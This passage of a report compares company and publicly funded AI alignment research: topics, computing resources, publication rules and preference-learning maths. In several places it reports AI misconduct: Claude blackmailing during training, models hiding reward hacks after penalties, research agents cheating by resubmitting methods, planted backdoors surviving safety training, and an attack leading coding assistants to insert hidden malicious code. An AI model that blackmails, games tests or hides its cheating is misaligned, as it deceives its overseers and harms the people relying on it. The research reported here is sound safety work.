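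Preference learning is the largest topic in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, and it is also where the two fields most often overlap. Companies need a working reward model, and ethics researchers want to know whose preferences it was trained on.

### Company and public research side by side

The table compares examples of company and publicly funded work. The times until company work is used come from the companies' own documents. The times for public work are rough judgements, based mostly on the length of grants and how much research remains.

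| Topic | Who | System studied | Guarantee or evidence sought | Time to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | Company: Anthropic | Claude | Low rates of misbehaviour, including in unfamiliar situations | About six months |
| Preference learning | Public, partly: Im and Li | Small open-weight models | Theorems about what a model learns fastest | Unknown |
| Interpretability | Company: Anthropic | Claude | Causes of particular incidents, signs of unwritten reasoning | Now to 18 months |
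| Interpretability | Public: AI Forge | Probably open-weight models | Experimental proof of what caused a failure | 12-month projects, then unknown |
| Monitoring | Company: Google | Gemini and small training runs | Measured rates of hidden shortcuts | Already affects training |
| Monitoring | Public: UK AISI | Frontier models from several companies | Trends across models | Already part of testing |
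| Robustness | Company: Anthropic | Filters that guard Claude | As many weaknesses found as by outside testers | Under eight months |
| Safe control of machines | Public: NSF safety programme | Robots, vehicles, power grids | Proofs or error bounds under stated conditions | Years |
| Rules and incentives | Public: Alignment Project | Mathematical models | Theorems | Years, if ever |
| Effects on people | Company: Anthropic | Claude and its users | Surveys and usage data | Varies |
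| Effects on people | Public: TRAILS | AI in health, transport and education | Evidence about trust and unequal effects | Varies |

Companies and public funders differ more in the evidence they want than in the names of their topics. A company with a release date wants to see a failure rate go down, and it can act on a result before anyone fully understands it. The risk is that the rate goes down only on the test, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The NSF projects aim for claims that hold under stated conditions. Such claims are safer to rely on, but they mostly concern machines rather than chatbots.

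Some publicly funded topics hardly appear in the companies' agendas, including home robots, power grids and the economics of supervising an AI that can forget its last audit. Companies unsurprisingly do little on robots and power grids, since their main products are language models. The gap in economics is more interesting, because companies will have to decide what their agents may remember whether or not there is a theory to guide them.

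#### Where the work overlaps

Publicly funded research and company research overlap most clearly in monitoring. On December 2, 2026, the day before Lindsey's post, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models and calls the subject a priority. AISI and Anthropic have both investigated an incident in which a model misbehaved during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The Tübingen project on models that recognise tests, funded by the Alignment Project, is close to OpenAI's work on metagaming.

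Public funders and AI companies also both support research on training models to behave well. The Alignment Project helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, in which outside researchers examined a kind of training that a company had recently described.

Industry and academia share topics more often than they write papers together. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. Only 1,919, about 9%, had authors from both industry and academia, and academics usually led. This is weak evidence about alignment research, because the count covers all of AI, and Microsoft's Asian laboratory and Alibaba contributed the most joint papers. But Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between universities and the companies they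 studied.

Interpretability is a partial exception. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared agenda by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. NSF funds the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of technical safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering models, and lists company and university researchers together.

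Lindsey and Nanda both co-wrote that shared agenda, and both of their teams have since turned to more immediate problems. If companies do less of the slow work of reverse-engineering models, universities are the natural place to continue it. Delaney and colleagues thought academia might suit this research particularly well because it does not need the largest models and produces publishable papers. NSF's shared service for studying open-weight models suits this research better than AI Forge's 12-month projects do, if researchers can also get grants long enough to use it.

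## Computing power and access to models

The machines and models available to universities limit how much of that slower research they can take on. Most alignment experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and a few could get 8 or 16. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no computing cluster, only four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer. About 85% of respondents had no budget for renting GPUs from a cloud company.

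The survey is small, and its organisers recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still uses its figures, which suggests that nobody has done a much better survey. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which combines a newer survey with counts of papers, also finds that companies dominate the high end of computing power.

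Many academics underestimate what four GPUs can do. Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, could repeat the training in 18 days, using well under half the total chip time. They want universities to do more controlled experiments of this kind, and give the example of CLIP, a model that links images with text. CLIP's early success made one part of its training method look more important than it was, and careful comparisons corrected this three years later.

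More chips don't reliably produce more influential research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from the main language-processing conferences. Papers that reported more computing power did somewhat better on several citation measures, but computing power explained little of the difference in citations. Many papers don't report their hardware, though, and the study leaves out experiments that researchers didn't try because they lacked the chips.

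### What a grant can train

A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. Suppose a university group wants to do preference training on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 60,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers. Training on those 120 million tokens takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would finish in four hours. DPO also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which adds about a third to the computation.

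The table compares this run with two larger ones. It leaves out prompts, failed attempts, testing and the frozen copy. The memory figures assume ordinary full training at 16 bytes per parameter.

| Run | Operations | Chip-hours | Memory | Cost on rented A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, 8 billion parameters | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 128 GB | About $20 |
| Preference training, 400 billion parameters | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 200 | 6,400 GB | About $1,000 |
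| Training on a trillion tokens, 400 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million | 6,400 GB | About $8 million |

The costs are based on a 2024 price from Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that reserving eight A100 chips on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.86 per chip-hour. An A100 is slower than the chip assumed in the chip-hours column, so the costs cover more hours than that column shows. They assume each A100 runs at half its top speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

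On these assumptions, the largest run costs ten times the $800,000 that NSF's safety programme offered for a small project, and the grant also has to support students. Newer chips are faster and prices change, but for the run to fit into the full $800,000, a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would have to cost no more than 48 cents an hour. At 2024 prices, even buying the chips would cost more than that. An H100 cost about $30,000, or 68 cents an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity.

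The middle row, preference training on a very large model, is the most interesting for alignment research. A typical academic can afford this experiment but has nowhere to run it, because it needs about 80 connected chips with 80 GB of memory each for a few hours. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents said their cluster couldn't join several machines together for one job. Training only a small set of added parameters takes much less memory, but loading the model at normal precision still fills ten such chips.

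Estimates like these tend to be optimistic. When Khandelwal and colleagues ran models with ordinary settings, training took about six times as long as predicted by a calculation that assumed full use of the chips. Even so, the smallest run in the table would take a day or two on a single chip, or less on four.

### Shared public computers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States time on federally funded supercomputers and on services that companies donate. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Applying is much easier than applying for a grant. Proposals run to less than three pages, and researchers can submit them at any time and hear back within three months (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). NAIRR's priorities include interpretability, security and trust. Three months is a long wait in a field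 where a typical project takes about four months, but groups that want to test their code first can get a smaller allocation within about two weeks.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a NAIRR-supported team that found an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal.

The five newest federally funded systems on Dahan and colleagues' list together have 1,360 H100-class chips. If they did nothing else, they could complete the trillion-token run in about 51 days, but hundreds of projects share them, many in other sciences. In 2024, *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot had allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That is 1.3 times what the trillion-token run needs if every chip works at full speed, and less than it needs at half speed. Most of the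 capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October.

Donations of computing services can be large, but researchers can't count on them. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), from the cloud company Voltage Park, announced a gift of a million H100 hours, more than half of what the trillion-token run needs. But by January 2026, the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused.

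By April 2025, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). That is a much higher share than the Alignment Project's success rate of at most 7.5%, although a three-page request takes little work to write and some of the 600 may still have been awaiting a decision. Approved projects may also get less than they requested, because the committee that matches them to machines can reduce the amount.

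In September 2026, NSF made the pilot more permanent by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) says in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by then. The new centre will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. Most of the centre's listed tasks are services, so the award shouldn't be counted as $35 million of new chips.

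Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $35 million in about eight hours. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, so it spends less than this on computing for research, but no plausible increase in NAIRR's funding would close the gap.

Well-funded universities also get most of the benefit from public machines. Between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing systems and roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Researchers elsewhere may not know how to apply, or may lack the staff to get their software running.

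Britain has a similar scheme, the AI Research Resource, with more powerful hardware. Its main supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia H100-class chips, four times as many as the five American systems. It could do the trillion-token run in about 13 days if no one else were using it. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. Alignment researchers can sometimes get time on government machines through AISI, and a few hours on a machine like Isambard-AI would be enough for preference training on a 400-billion-parameter model.

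### Looking inside large open-weight models

Interpretability researchers often need to run a large model and observe or change what happens inside it, but don't need to train one. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded service at Northeastern University, lets them do this without owning the hardware.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, takes up about 810 GB, so a researcher with four 80 GB chips can't load it in its normal form. NDIF can load a model once on shared machines and let many people use it at the same time. A researcher writes a short program specifying which internal values to read or alter. The software turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked for.

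In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a smaller Llama model the words "The truth is the" and force three of its artificial neurons to a high value. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This is the sort of causal test that AI Forge wants for real operations, and it takes about a dozen lines of code.

The researchers built the service because most academics were studying weak models. In their survey, 60.6% of interpretability papers published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Much better models were available to download by then, so the researchers partly blamed engineering difficulties. The survey is now old, and today's small models are considerably more capable, but the memory problem remains.

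NDIF is free to researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory offers Llama 3.1 405B and many other open-weight models through its own service (ALCF, 2026). The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a contest, planned to let each team request up to 10,000 hours on H200s, a more recent Nvidia chip. That is enough for about 50 of the 400-billion-parameter preference runs in the table, if the chips are available at the same time.

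### Which questions need which models

The questions below come mostly from research described earlier. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

| Question | What researchers need | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which values does preference training teach fastest? | Small open-weight model | Researchers' time |
| Can a new training method reduce sycophancy? | Small open-weight model | Researchers' time |
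| Does a mechanism found in a small model also exist in a large one? | Large open-weight model, with its internals visible | Memory and engineering |
| How do capable agents go wrong over days of work? | Large open-weight model | Computing cost |
| Which part of Claude's training led to blackmail? | Anthropic's checkpoints and training data | Anthropic's permission |
| Does flattery change what users do over several months? | A company's usage logs | Permission and privacy |

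The best recent evidence of how much researchers can learn from small models comes from a company. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before getting any results. It would then train the model for about half an hour on one H200, and a separate program would score the outcome. The agents had the names of the benchmarks that counted but not the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge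 or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience of these faults to spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven faults the researchers tackled. The comparison was uneven because the agents could try around 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs after a test. The result still shows that automated trial and error works well on faults that researchers can already measure.

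A university could afford this work, and the code is public. The 1,601 methods took about 800 chip-hours to train, which is a little over a week on four H200s, although testing them takes more. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000.

Using AI is also getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Open-weight models also help, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best ones that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier.

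This weakens the case that universities can't do useful alignment research without enormous budgets, but it is less relevant to research on the newest models. Roodman and Bye found that the price of using a model was falling six times faster than the price of the computing power needed to train one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of a given ability had fallen rapidly, but that the cost of running the benchmarks themselves had stayed flat or risen. A researcher who always wants to study the latest model keeps paying the higher price.

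Trial and error also cannot replace researchers where nobody has a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), co-written by Geoffrey Irving of AISI, warns that automated research could contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

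### Do small-model results carry over to large ones?

For each fault, Chen and colleagues applied a promising method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement on the hidden benchmark held up in all ten cases. The larger models also generally did better in audits, in which another AI held conversations designed to bring out the fault.

This is good evidence that the methods carry over to larger models, but only across a fairly small range of sizes. Going from 8 billion parameters to 400 billion is a 50-fold increase, and companies don't publish the size of their frontier models. The agents also reduced all ten faults together in models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, but they developed those methods on the large models themselves. That shows the search for methods works at a larger scale, but not whether a finished method carries over. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether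 the improvements persist after heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies now rely on to make agents more capable.

The choice of benchmarks may matter as much as model size. When the agents tried to improve performance on just one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. Success on a single test in a small university project is therefore weak evidence about any other model, including another small one.

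Some faults may not show up in small models. A model that can't tell it is being tested won't behave differently in tests. A two-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to reproduce a problem that worries Anthropic's interpretability team, reasoning that models don't write out. Faults can also be harder to remove from larger models. When Anthropic researchers planted hidden bad behaviour in models in 2024, it survived safety training best in the largest ones. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a fault too minor to measure in one generation of models could become dangerous in the next.

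It seems reasonable to trust small models for comparing training methods on familiar faults, but to be much more careful about using them to rule out a danger. Public machines could help test whether results from small models hold in larger ones without much computing time. NDIF lets researchers develop an experiment on a small model and run the same code on a large one, and trying a preference-training method at 400 billion parameters takes only a few hundred chip-hours. These tests would not show how a method behaves in Claude or Gemini.

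### What only the companies can provide

More money would help with any question that researchers can answer using open-weight models, but it wouldn't get a university the data that Anthropic used to train Claude. Kutasov and colleagues could trace Claude's blackmail to its safety training because they knew what that training contained. An outsider using Claude could have elicited the same behavior but would have had no way to find its cause.

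Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% result used only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

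A university could easily have put together 2,400 examples, but it couldn't have obtained the checkpoint, which Anthropic doesn't sell or publish. One of the three researchers, Jiaxin Wen, is at UC Berkeley, and Chen was on an Anthropic fellowship. Academics can therefore sometimes do this work inside the company, but the company then decides who takes part and what they may study.

NDIF's *The Fabric* points out that ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini doesn't reveal what happens inside the model. NAIRR's model services from Anthropic and OpenAI only make that use cheaper, and AI Forge hasn't committed to offering more than that.

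*After the Award* (2026) examined ten schemes that give academics AI models or computing, six of them run by frontier companies. It mainly criticizes administrators for counting seats and credits, even though an award may never lead to any research. For example, a team might be unable to activate its credits, or might not have permission to use the account with the data it wants to study. These obstacles affect even researchers who only need a model's replies.

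Companies have reasonable grounds for withholding some things. A stolen copy of a frontier model could be dangerous as well as expensive, training data are a trade secret, and usage logs contain many private conversations. The risk of theft may have a technical solution. Bau Lab, the Northeastern group behind NDIF, proposes letting researchers probe a large model through a service like NDIF without holding its parameters. A company could run such a service for its own models. It would have to limit what researchers can extract, since enough internal data might help someone copy the model or bypass its safeguards. Usage logs would need separate privacy protections.

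Fully open models are currently the best substitute. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models, one of which Chen and colleagues used. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to the institute for open models and the computing to build them, far more than NSF spent on its safety programme. With Olmo, a university can remove documents from the training data, retrain from a checkpoint and see whether a fault disappears. This can show how stories about rogue AIs affect a model's behaviour, but the university has to rely on Anthropic to find out whether the same thing happened in Claude.

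## What each side publishes and when

A university that takes federal money must make its papers and, increasingly, the data behind them public. A frontier AI company has few such duties and mostly decides for itself what to disclose about models such as Claude or Gemini. But the university rules apply mainly to papers that researchers choose to write, so failed experiments at universities can go unreported too.

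### Free papers and shared data

For about a decade, US agencies let journals keep publicly funded papers behind a paywall for up to 12 months. In 2022, Alondra Nelson, who was then running the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked agencies to end that delay by the end of 2025 and to make the supporting data public (*Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*).

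For awards made since January 22, 2026, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) requires researchers to put the accepted manuscript (the text after peer review) in a free public repository by the day of publication. They must share the supporting data at the same time, unless the data management and sharing plan they wrote before the project was funded justified an exception. NSF accepts privacy as a reason, but also the "legitimate interest of investigators", which could cover a lot. It now expects researchers to share software within a reasonable time, which it previously only encouraged.

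The newer rules probably don't apply to the twenty projects in NSF's safety programme. According to UW–Madison Libraries' *NSF Public Access Updates Now Avaialble* (2026), older awards will likely stay under the older rules, which allow the 12-month delay. The 2023 call required a data management plan, but NSF's rules let applicants simply state that they needed no detailed plan and justify why.

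In machine learning the permitted delay hardly matters, because researchers usually post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them. Im and Li's paper was free to read about five weeks before ICML accepted it. The delay probably matters more in robotics and control theory, where journals are more important and where most of the safety programme's money went.

Access to a paper also doesn't always include permission to reuse it. GAO's *Federal Research* (2026), an audit of nine agencies for Congress, found that NSF's plan did not specify how others may share, modify or use the papers NSF funds. NSF officials said they would address this in their next grant guide.

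Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), acted earlier. Since April 2022 it has required immediate free access to journal articles, normally under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Articles must also state how readers can access the underlying data. UKRI is one of the Alignment Project's backers, but it wrote this policy for its own grants, and AISI pays Alignment Project teams under separate agreements.

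### The 2026 argument over fees

In 2026, the White House tried to cut what the government pays publishers. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Scholarly Publishing Costs Under Scrutiny by Trump Administration* that OSTP was apparently repealing Nelson's memo. A House committee asked NSF to pause its new access rules until the memo was repealed. The president's budget request would also bar federal spending on "prohibitively high publishing costs".

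On May 29, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for all federal grants, including limits on paying publication fees. NSF then drafted a grant guide to match. The draft's summary disallowed publication costs, but its budget instructions still listed page charges as an allowable expense (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). The draft never defined "publication costs" (R&D World, *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*).

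NSF charges nothing to deposit a manuscript, so in theory nobody has to pay a fee to comply. But almost all the commercial publishers GAO interviewed said they would offer federally funded authors only options with a publication charge. The average charge in 2024 was about $3,000 to $4,000 at the hundred journals that publish the most federally funded research. Under the draft, a researcher could have owed a fee that the grant was not allowed to cover.

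NSF has since dropped the plan to follow OMB, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). Congress has blocked the OMB rule, but the block expires on December 11 (AIBS, 2026, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*).

For alignment research, I would expect the fees to matter less than another part of the OMB proposal.

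It would let agencies end active grants whenever their priorities change, and a team that loses its students halfway through a project may never finish the paper. The big machine-learning conferences publish papers online at no charge to readers or authors.

### Terms attached to AI Forge and the Alignment Project

Since 1985, US policy has been to leave unclassified fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, but a defence contract for other work can require the agency's approval before anyone publishes. DARPA describes AI Forge projects as fundamental research, which suggests that researchers can publish their results freely.

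Other parts of DARPA's June 2026 request to universities suggest that publication could be restricted. DARPA asked whether universities could handle classified work or sensitive but unclassified information. It also gave publication restrictions as an example of contract terms that can delay a university in signing. DARPA may have asked only to find out what each university could do, but in the request it neither promised researchers that they could publish freely nor said how long a review could take.

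DARPA also intends the forum's members, which include AI companies, to share any intellectual property the projects produce, "preferably" under an open-source licence. If a team shared its method with the members but didn't release it under an open licence, the companies could use it while other universities could not.

The Alignment Project's publication terms are less clear. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* refers to "standard terms and conditions" and has no rule on open access, approval or publication dates. Its list of eligible costs omits journal fees, and anything not listed is ineligible, so a team would have to claim a fee as overhead or find the money elsewhere. For a different scheme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI expects progress updates and regular meetings, and pays only after receiving reports on milestones. Such reports go to the funder and may not be published.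 At least one group with Alignment Project money has posted a paper, the midtraining study of September 2026, so the project's terms evidently allow posting.

| Source of money | Papers | Data and code | Longest delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, awards before January 22, 2026 | Free in NSF's repository | Data plan required, software sharing encouraged | 12 months |
| NSF, awards since then | Free in NSF's repository | Data due with the paper, software within a reasonable time | None |
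| UKRI | Free, normally with reuse rights | Statement on access to data | None |
| AI Forge | No rule in DARPA's request | Shared within the forum, preferably open source | No rule in DARPA's request |
| Alignment Project | No rule in the cost guidance | No rule in the cost guidance | No rule in the cost guidance |
| Frontier companies | Mostly the company's choice | The company's choice | None set for research |

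### What companies decide to release

Companies mainly publish research papers, blog posts and system cards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but not their research.

System cards can come late or contain little detail. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the document appeared weeks after the model and that one AI governance expert called it "meager". That same month, Google published a 145-page plan for making advanced AI safe. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the plan, disagrees with parts of it but credits Google for writing it down and answering objections. The plan doesn't make up for the thin report, because a plan is easier to publish than bad test results for a product already on sale.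 Google has since reported on its models in much more detail, as the long report on Gemini 4 Argon shows.

Most information about what happens before companies publish comes from their staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing current and former employees, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait for generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of looking hostile to OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses.

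Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell most steeply at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, which gives the general claim some support. But that decline came before the newspaper's report, and a count of published papers can't show why other papers went unpublished or whether they were about safety.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October 2024, wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry but that OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after concluding that the company's economics team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI disputed that its research had narrowed. These cases are good evidence that companies review research for more than its accuracy. But neither is about alignment, and people who resign over a policy are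 not a fair sample of those who work under it, so the cases are very poor evidence of how many alignment findings stay private, which only the companies could count.

Some of AI companies' reasons for withholding research are better than others. Security is a good reason not to publish a working method for getting past a filter on biological weapons, but not a reason to hide that a chatbot flatters people. Competition explains much more of what they withhold, including a six-month wait for strategic papers, but this secrecy protects the company, not the public.

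### Google publishes a mistake

Companies sometimes publish information that makes them look careless. Google, for example, reported that an accidental penalty had taught a model to stop mentioning its hacks. Google could have fixed the error without disclosing it, and outsiders would have had no way of knowing.

OpenAI researchers had already produced much the same effect deliberately in 2025, by penalising a model for thinking openly about cheating, so a conference reviewer might well have rejected Google's finding as a repeat. But Google added evidence that a developer can cause the effect by accident, which matters more to other developers than another deliberate demonstration would.

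Google also risked fairly little by disclosing this. The run was small, no customer used the resulting model, and the outcome supported a policy that Google wanted to defend. Anthropic similarly risked little with its account of the blackmail problem. Kutasov and colleagues reported that the obvious remedy had barely worked, but by then they could also report a much better one. Neither case shows what a company would do if it found a serious fault in a current product and did not know how to fix it.

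### About a year, on both sides

If Im and Li began their research when Im started the doctorate in 2023, it took at most 15 months, and probably less than a year, to reach publication in March 2024.

Anthropic found the blackmail problem while training Claude 4 and disclosed it in the system card when the models came out in May 2025. That was faster than any grant-funded project could have been. But the explanation of what caused the problem and which remedies worked came out in May 2026, at least a year after the discovery.

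So the company was not much faster to publish, if at all, but it acted much sooner, releasing improved models to users about six months before it published the explanation. During those months, a university group trying to remove the same fault from an open-weight model had to find its own remedy. These are only two cases, chosen because their dates are public, and nobody seems to have measured the usual delay on either side.

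### What other people can repeat

Anyone with a suitable chip can repeat Im and Li's main experiment, because Meta released the model and Anthropic released the statements. Companies can choose to be just as open. In the study where Anthropic's AI agents fixed faults in small models, the models had open weights and the code is public.

Outsiders can test the general ideas from work on Claude or Gemini by using another model. They can try Anthropic's remedy on it, or penalize its reasoning and see whether it starts hiding its hacks. These tests can't confirm the rates that Anthropic reported for Claude, but knowing whether the general ideas hold is more useful.

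Public funders' rules don't guarantee that other teams can repeat an experiment. NSF's notice lists data and software but not model weights, though weights might count as "other supporting materials". Without the weights, another team has to train the model again, and small differences in settings can change the result.

A bigger problem is that few academics get much credit for repeating someone else's work. Conferences ask reviewers to judge originality, and doctoral students need papers to get jobs. CLIP's misleading early results, for example, went uncorrected for three years.

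Negative results are less likely to be published. The best measurement of this comes from outside AI. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) tracked experiments run through an NSF-sponsored programme, including those that were never published. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, mostly because researchers had not written up the null results. Machine learning has cheaper experiments and faster publication, so the figure may not carry over, but researchers have the same incentive. NSF's new rule on sharing data at publication would not have revealed most of the missing studies, because they were never published.

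## Preference learning: the methods and who paid for them

Preference learning is probably the easiest branch of alignment research to trace to its funders, because its main papers are free to read and most of them acknowledge their funders at the end. The papers also share a mathematical model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### Turning choices into scores

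People struggle to give consistent marks out of ten, but they can usually say which of two things they like better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found this when people judged video clips of simulated robots.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

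P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this.

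To build a reward model, researchers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, using this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer two points higher. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

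*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI used preference learning to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that came out before ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by keeping the pairs from each prompt together.

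The reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by people whose judgements they had trained on. For other people, the figure was about 70%. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The models could therefore predict a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor could, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Earning a high score without drifting too far

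RLHF uses the reward model to train the language model. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, and π_ref(y) for the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The aim is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers the model now gives, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strong the penalty is for moving away.

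Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. The best trade-off is to give the better answer 55% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.1.

Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that people had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It might also settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in the video game Pong when they collected all the human judgements at the start of training. Their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. They got better results by collecting new judgements throughout training.

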